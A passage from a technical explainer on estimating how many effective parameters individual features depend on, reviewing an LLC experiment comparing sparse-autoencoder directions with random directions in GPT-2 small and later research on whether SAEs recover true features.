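| 1 | 10.0 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

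At the loosest tolerance, a tenfold difference almost disappears. A useful test would therefore vary the tolerance over a range and compare the estimates with both this predicted curve and the exact counts.

The next step would be to disguise the construction by inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers, which changes the individual weights but none of the counts. If an estimator's answers then change a great deal, it is responding to how the network stores the features. One could then add nonlinear features, such as the seven-parameter ReLU example, whose count is either five or two depending on its weights, and the tanh network with three unused units.

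Compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer would produce more realistic features with known roles. But knowing what a feature does is not enough to know how many effective parameters it depends on. Compiled networks contain many weights that are exactly zero, and changing some of these would alter a feature. One could use the gradient rank as a lower limit, get an upper limit from a region like the one in the tanh example, and keep only the features for which the two limits agree.

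Finally, one could add a little random noise to all the weights, since trained networks rarely contain exact zeros. When all the weights of the 210-weight feature are zero, its exact count is 10. Almost any noise would make the feature slightly nonzero and raise the exact count to 20, although the feature's behavior would hardly change. If the noise is small enough, an estimator with a sensible tolerance should still give about 10, and approach 20 only when the tolerance is strict enough to detect the noise.

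## What the estimates showed for features of GPT-2 small

Only one published experiment seems to have estimated effective parameter counts for single features of a language model. Banuel Dabbah and Boag posted it in July 2024 and called it exploratory. They tested whether LLC estimates differ between the directions found by an SAE and random directions in the same layer. The estimates did differ, very clearly in one version, but the difference is much harder to explain.

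### The experiment

Banuel Dabbah and Boag used the first 500 decoder directions of an SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 small and 500 random directions in the same layer, all of length one. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up directions to rebuild the activations. The inputs were 213 sequences of 32 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

In the functional version, the feature was the projection onto the direction, set to zero wherever it fell below one standard deviation of that direction's projections. They didn't try to optimize this threshold. The behavioral version used the plain projection. For each version, they ran one sweep of 32 combinations of sampler settings and hand-picked one that gave good-looking graphs. A batch of 500 estimates took about 25 minutes on eight graphics cards, or about 24 seconds of one card's time per direction.

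To measure how well an estimate separates the two groups, they guessed that every direction above some cutoff came from the SAE. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of SAE and random directions with estimates below x, the error rate at the best cutoff is

δ = ½(1 − max |P(x) − Q(x)|)

An estimate that carried no information would give 50%. The results were:

| Version | SAE directions: mean LLC (standard deviation) | Random directions: mean LLC (standard deviation) | Error rate δ |
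|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 60.67 (15.24) | 21.90 (2.51) | 0.4% |
| Behavioral | 52.74 (2.66) | 47.80 (1.26) | 8.5% |

An error rate of 0.4% means the best cutoff misclassified four of the 1,000 directions. Banuel Dabbah and Boag note that four errors are too few to estimate the rate well. The rate is also biased slightly low because they chose the cutoff using the same 1,000 directions.

The means in the two rows can't be compared, since each version had its own settings. The functional version also differs from the other in measuring the feature instead of the output and in having a threshold. Either difference could explain why it separates the groups better, and running it without a threshold would show which.

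### Simpler measurements

Banuel Dabbah and Boag first checked whether a simpler measurement, sparsity, could explain the functional result. They measured it per token, as the share of tokens on which the thresholded feature is zero, and for whole sequences, by combining a feature's values over all 32 tokens into one number. They concluded that sparsity could not fully explain the result.

Next they tried ablation, replacing each feature's value with zero or with its average over the data and measuring the KL divergence from the original output. Averaging this effect over all the data separated the groups poorly, but using only the inputs that activated the feature most strongly worked much better. With the top 16 inputs and replacement by the average, the error rate was 1%, or ten directions out of 1,000. A measure of how concentrated the effect was, using the top eight inputs and replacement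 by zero, had an error rate of 4.6%.

With so few errors, the difference between four and ten is weak evidence that the functional LLC separates the groups better. Ablation also takes much less compute, because it only runs the model forward and needs no sampling. There would be little reason to use the LLC just to recognize SAE directions.

The functional LLC is more interesting because it depends on the weights before the feature, while ablation tests what happens after it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.47 among SAE directions and 0.38 among random ones. The correlation for random directions came mostly from a few with high values on both measures, and it nearly disappeared among directions below the median. Banuel Dabbah and Boag suggest that these few may lie close to real features by chance.

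They offer two explanations for the correlation among SAE directions, and both could be true. One is that SAE directions only approximate the model's true features, and the better approximations score higher on both measures. The other is that the model uses more of its weights for features that matter more for its output.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the first explanation. It tested more than 600 SAEs and found that the features contributing most to a model's computation tended to be more redundant and less likely to have a single meaning. For one common type of SAE, the single-meaning score was 61.5 for the quarter of features that contributed most and 69.9 for the quarter that contributed least. This pattern was weaker for ordinary ReLU SAEs and slightly reversed for two other types. If the pattern holds for GPT-2 small, a large ablation effect is not a sign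 of a better approximation.

A third possible explanation is that some features take larger values than others. Ablation replaces a feature with its average, which changes the activations more when the feature varies a lot, so ablating such a feature has a larger effect. The functional loss also grows with the feature's size. Size alone could therefore produce a correlation even if importance were unrelated to the number of weights.

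Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B. They followed each attention head and MLP through training and compared changes in the average curvature of its loss with changes in the effect of removing it. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. It fell to 0.07 when they also controlled for how strongly the predictions respond to scaling the component's output up or down, so output strength accounted for most of the correlation. Some correlation was built in because their loss includes the effect on the predictions. The functional LLC doesn't have this built-in link.

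### Should random directions need more parameters?

In a comment on the post, Lucius Bushnaq questioned whether random directions should have lower estimates. A random direction probably mixes many features, each computed by its own circuit. Breaking any of those circuits would change the mixture, but a single feature would change only if its own circuit broke. The random direction should therefore depend on more parameters than a single feature does.

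Banuel Dabbah replied that they had considered this and hadn't known what to expect. Another possibility is that features are correlated and influence the values along every direction in the layer, random or not. All directions would then share a background dependence on the weights, and a real feature would have its own circuit on top of that. Under this model, the average SAE direction has an LLC of about 22 from the background and 39 from its own circuit. Dabbah thought the results gave some evidence for this model but said it needed more research.

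Bushnaq's argument is correct for exact counts. In the quadratic approximation, we can show that a loose tolerance doesn't reverse the order of features and mixtures if the layer's features are all similar. A mixture contains only a little of each feature, but a sampler counts these small effects as fractions instead of dropping them, and the fractions add up.

Suppose that each of the layer's 768 perpendicular directions holds one feature, and that no two features share weights. A random direction of length one mixes the features with coefficients whose squares add up to one. For any two inputs, the dot product of the mixture's gradients is the average of the features' dot products, weighted by the squared coefficients. The soft count is a concave function of the matrix of these dot products, so the mixture's soft count is at least the weighted average of the features' soft counts. If every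 feature had an LLC estimate of 60, a random direction would have at least 60.

The measured order must come from something this calculation leaves out. One candidate is the large number of directions along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose that 150 of the 768 directions hold features with an estimate of 60, and that the other 618 are these low-variation directions, with estimates near zero. The weighted average for a typical random direction is then only about 12. Such a direction could mix 150 circuits, as Bushnaq described, and still have an estimate of 22. Other candidates are the threshold, weights that several features share, and samples that move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

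The spread of the estimates doesn't settle the question either. The experiment found that random directions have similar estimates and that the estimates for SAE directions vary with the size of their circuits, as the background model predicts. But the estimates for random directions would also be similar if each reflected a sum of many circuits.

The result supports the claim that, at these settings, SAE directions in this layer differ from typical random ones in how weight changes affect them. It is weaker evidence that each SAE direction has a localized computation behind it. Banuel Dabbah and Boag had predicted that real features would behave differently from other directions, but not whether the estimates for real features would be higher or lower, so the opposite result would also have confirmed their prediction.

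### Other objections

Several commenters thought the comparison was too easy. The activations in a layer vary far more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random direction is unlike anything the model uses. One commenter called random directions a weak baseline and suggested using combinations of SAE features, or directions toward other activations of the model. Another asked whether an average of several SAE features would look different from a single one. If it didn't, the estimate might be detecting an interesting region of the layer instead of individual features. Neither comment received a reply.

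*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a better baseline in a later test of SAEs. Some of its random directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the layer's activations, then scaled to length one. Such directions tend to point where the activations vary most. If SAE directions still had clearly higher estimates than these, the difference could not be explained merely by random directions pointing where the activations vary little.

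Layer 9 is also late in a network with 12 blocks. Banuel Dabbah raised this in the reply to Bushnaq, and said they were looking at earlier layers. Reading the same feature at a later layer usually gives a higher count. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that many SAE features pass through from the previous layer. Following one feature from layer to layer would show how much reading it later raises its estimate.

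Bushnaq also asked whether they had tried the method on small networks whose answer can be worked out on paper. Bushnaq had seen samplers sometimes give numbers that were "obviously nonsense", though in a few tests they had ranked whole networks correctly. Lau and colleagues had by then matched the known values for deep linear networks, but nobody had checked the values for single features. Banuel Dabbah agreed that the numerical methods had limits and said they were now turning to simpler settings.

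Bushnaq added that counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian can often rank networks just as well. Banuel Dabbah promised to make the comparison. For these features, an exact count of zeros would mostly repeat the sparsity check, because the number of nonzero eigenvalues is probably close to the number of tokens that activate the feature.

The soft count would be a better comparison, and evidence from Pythia-1B suggests it might be enough. Ji and colleagues approximated the eigenvalues for all 144 heads and MLPs, then compared their estimate with one that included the loss's fourth-order terms. Those terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03% at the strictest tolerance they checked, as long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions. If features behave the same way, sampling adds almost nothing to the eigenvalues near the trained weights.

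### Could the size of the features explain the gap?

Higher variance alone can give a group of features higher estimates, even when every direction has length one. Banuel Dabbah and Boag report no control for this. Their threshold adapts to each direction's standard deviation, but the loss doesn't.

SAE directions probably have higher variance than random ones, although the experiment did not measure this. A random direction holds on average 1/768 of the layer's variance, or 0.13%. Training an SAE reduces squared reconstruction error, which favors directions that hold more.

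The mean estimate for SAE directions is 2.77 times the mean for random ones. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that at strict tolerances the estimate for a component grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the inverse temperature. A higher variance acts like a higher inverse temperature, so if GPT-2's features follow the same law, 5.5 times as much variance would be enough to produce the whole gap (5.5^0.6 is about 2.8). An SAE direction would then need to hold only 0.7% of the layer's variance.

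The narrow spread among random directions is evidence against this explanation. Salfati found that eight dimensions held about 95% of the variance in GPT-2's middle blocks. If layer 9 is similar, random directions should differ considerably in variance depending on how far they point along those eight dimensions, with a standard deviation of at least about half the mean. Under the 0.6 power law, the estimates should then have a standard deviation of nearly 30% of their mean, but the measured figure was 11%. The estimates may therefore depend less on variance than the law implies. Most of the variance may also come from a few unusual tokens, which would make it a poor measure of a feature's size on other tokens.

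This would be easy to check by plotting each direction's estimate against its variance, comparing SAE and random directions with equal variance, or dividing every feature by its standard deviation and repeating the experiment. Until someone does, it's unclear how much of the gap reflects the number of weights behind a feature and how much reflects the feature's size.

### Why the estimates are not literal counts

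Doubling the functional means gives about 121 effective parameters for an SAE direction and 44 for a random one. The exact count for a typical feature of GPT-2 small is probably much higher than 121. If a random direction's projections are roughly normally distributed around zero, about 16% of the 6,816 tokens, or nearly 1,100, exceed the threshold. Almost every one of these tokens should add an independent gradient, so the exact count for a random direction would be around 1,000 instead of 44.

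The estimate is lower because it leaves out most of the directions with small effects. How many it leaves out depends on the tolerance, and the post doesn't list the settings that determine it. There may be no natural choice of tolerance. Ji and colleagues found no gap in the eigenvalues of Pythia-1B's components, so their counts kept growing as the tolerance got stricter. At the same rate of growth, a tenfold increase in the inverse temperature would raise 121 to about 480.

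The sampler may also have moved too far from the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, standard settings let SGLD move each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended almost entirely on that pull. The exploding gradients in the GPT-2 experiment suggest that its sampler also reached regions where the loss was very steep.

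Replacing the loss L with log(1 + L) made the runs more stable but may have changed the estimates. Suppose the code used β = 1/log n and counted each of the 213 sequences as one example, so that nβ was about 40. An estimate of 60.67 would then mean an average recorded loss of 1.5, which corresponds to an L of about 3.5. The two losses are nearly equal only when L is much smaller than that. If each token counted as an example, the average recorded loss would be only about 0.08 and the replacement would hardly matter.

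The order of the two groups may be more reliable than the estimated values. Wang and colleagues take the same view of their estimates for attention heads. But the order can also depend on the settings. Repeating the experiment at several inverse temperatures would show whether SAE directions still rank first.

### What an SAE direction represents

Even if the estimates were exact, they would be effective parameter counts for directions learned by an SAE, which may not be the features the model uses. Since the GPT-2 experiment, several studies have tested SAEs on artificial data where the true features are known, with discouraging results.

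Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied how many features an SAE allows to be active at once. In one test, the data had five features, two of them active on average, and the first tended to appear with each of the others. An SAE that allowed two active features learned all five correctly. They started another SAE at the correct answer but allowed only 1.8 active features, and training moved it away from that answer. The directions for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature's direction. In data where the first feature tended to be absent when the others were active, they came to include a negative amount of it.

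The cause is the training objective. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number of active features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B is around 200 to 250, but most public SAEs allow fewer than 100.

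Mixing of this kind raises the exact count. Suppose two features each have 20 effective parameters, with equal curvatures and no shared weights. A direction with a coefficient of 0.98 on the first and 0.2 on the second has 40. In the soft count, the result depends on the tolerance:

| Cutoff, relative to a pure feature's curvatures | Pure feature | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 35.8 |
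| 1 | 10.0 | 10.6 |

At a strict tolerance, a small impurity nearly doubles the count, so Bushnaq's argument about random directions also applies to SAE directions. Some of the high estimates for those directions may come from poor separation of features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, with 20 active on average. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance in the activations.

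They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values. In one version, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These restricted SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior. The usual evidence that SAE directions are real features is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2024.

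This makes the GPT-2 result more interesting in one respect, because the functional LLC did distinguish SAE directions from random ones. It would be worth estimating the functional LLC for the directions of a restricted SAE. If the estimates were near 22, the LLC would detect something that the standard tests miss. If they were near 60, training may only need to turn a random direction slightly toward where the activations vary.

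Even a good SAE may split one multidimensional feature into many directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs covered it with up to dozens of directions, each active on a short arc. Two coordinates describe the circle, so nearly all these directions would depend on the weights that produce both coordinates. The parameter count for each direction could be sensible, but adding the counts would include the same weights dozens of times. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs split features this way in real models, and the SAEs in their tests did not when the points also varied in distance from the center.

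The experiment also used only the decoder direction of each SAE feature, not the encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active and can exclude other features that overlap with the decoder direction, while a projection onto that direction includes all of them. The estimate of 60.67 is therefore an average for projections with a threshold, not for the activations that the SAE computes. Running the same estimate on the encoder's output would test SAE features more directly.

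Training an SAE with a different random seed can also change which directions are available to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with another seed, although common and clear ones tend to be stable. Comparing estimates for stable and unstable directions would be a better test than comparing SAE directions with random ones, because both groups would come from the same training process.

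### Later work

Banuel Dabbah and Boag planned to repeat the experiment on other models and SAEs, develop a theory to explain it, and examine unusual cases such as SAE features with estimates like those of random directions. They seem to have published no results from this work, as the LessWrong author page for the experiment still listed only the original post in October 2026. Nobody else appears to have published a feature-targeted estimate.

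The closest later work uses weight sampling for other purposes. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used it to sort tokens into 510 clusters in the language model Pythia-14M, then looked for SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M that were unusually active on the same tokens. It found a match for 259 of the clusters (51%). So the two methods pick out some of the same patterns in text, but the comparison didn't measure how many parameters any of those features depend on.

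Ji and colleagues come closer to a count, although for attention heads and MLPs instead of features. Among the components that match brackets in Pythia-1B, changes in the count during training were almost uncorrelated with changes in the effect of removing the component (rank correlation 0.09). These components became more important mainly because existing directions had larger effects. If features develop in the same way, a feature could become more important without needing more parameters, and a high count would be a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.
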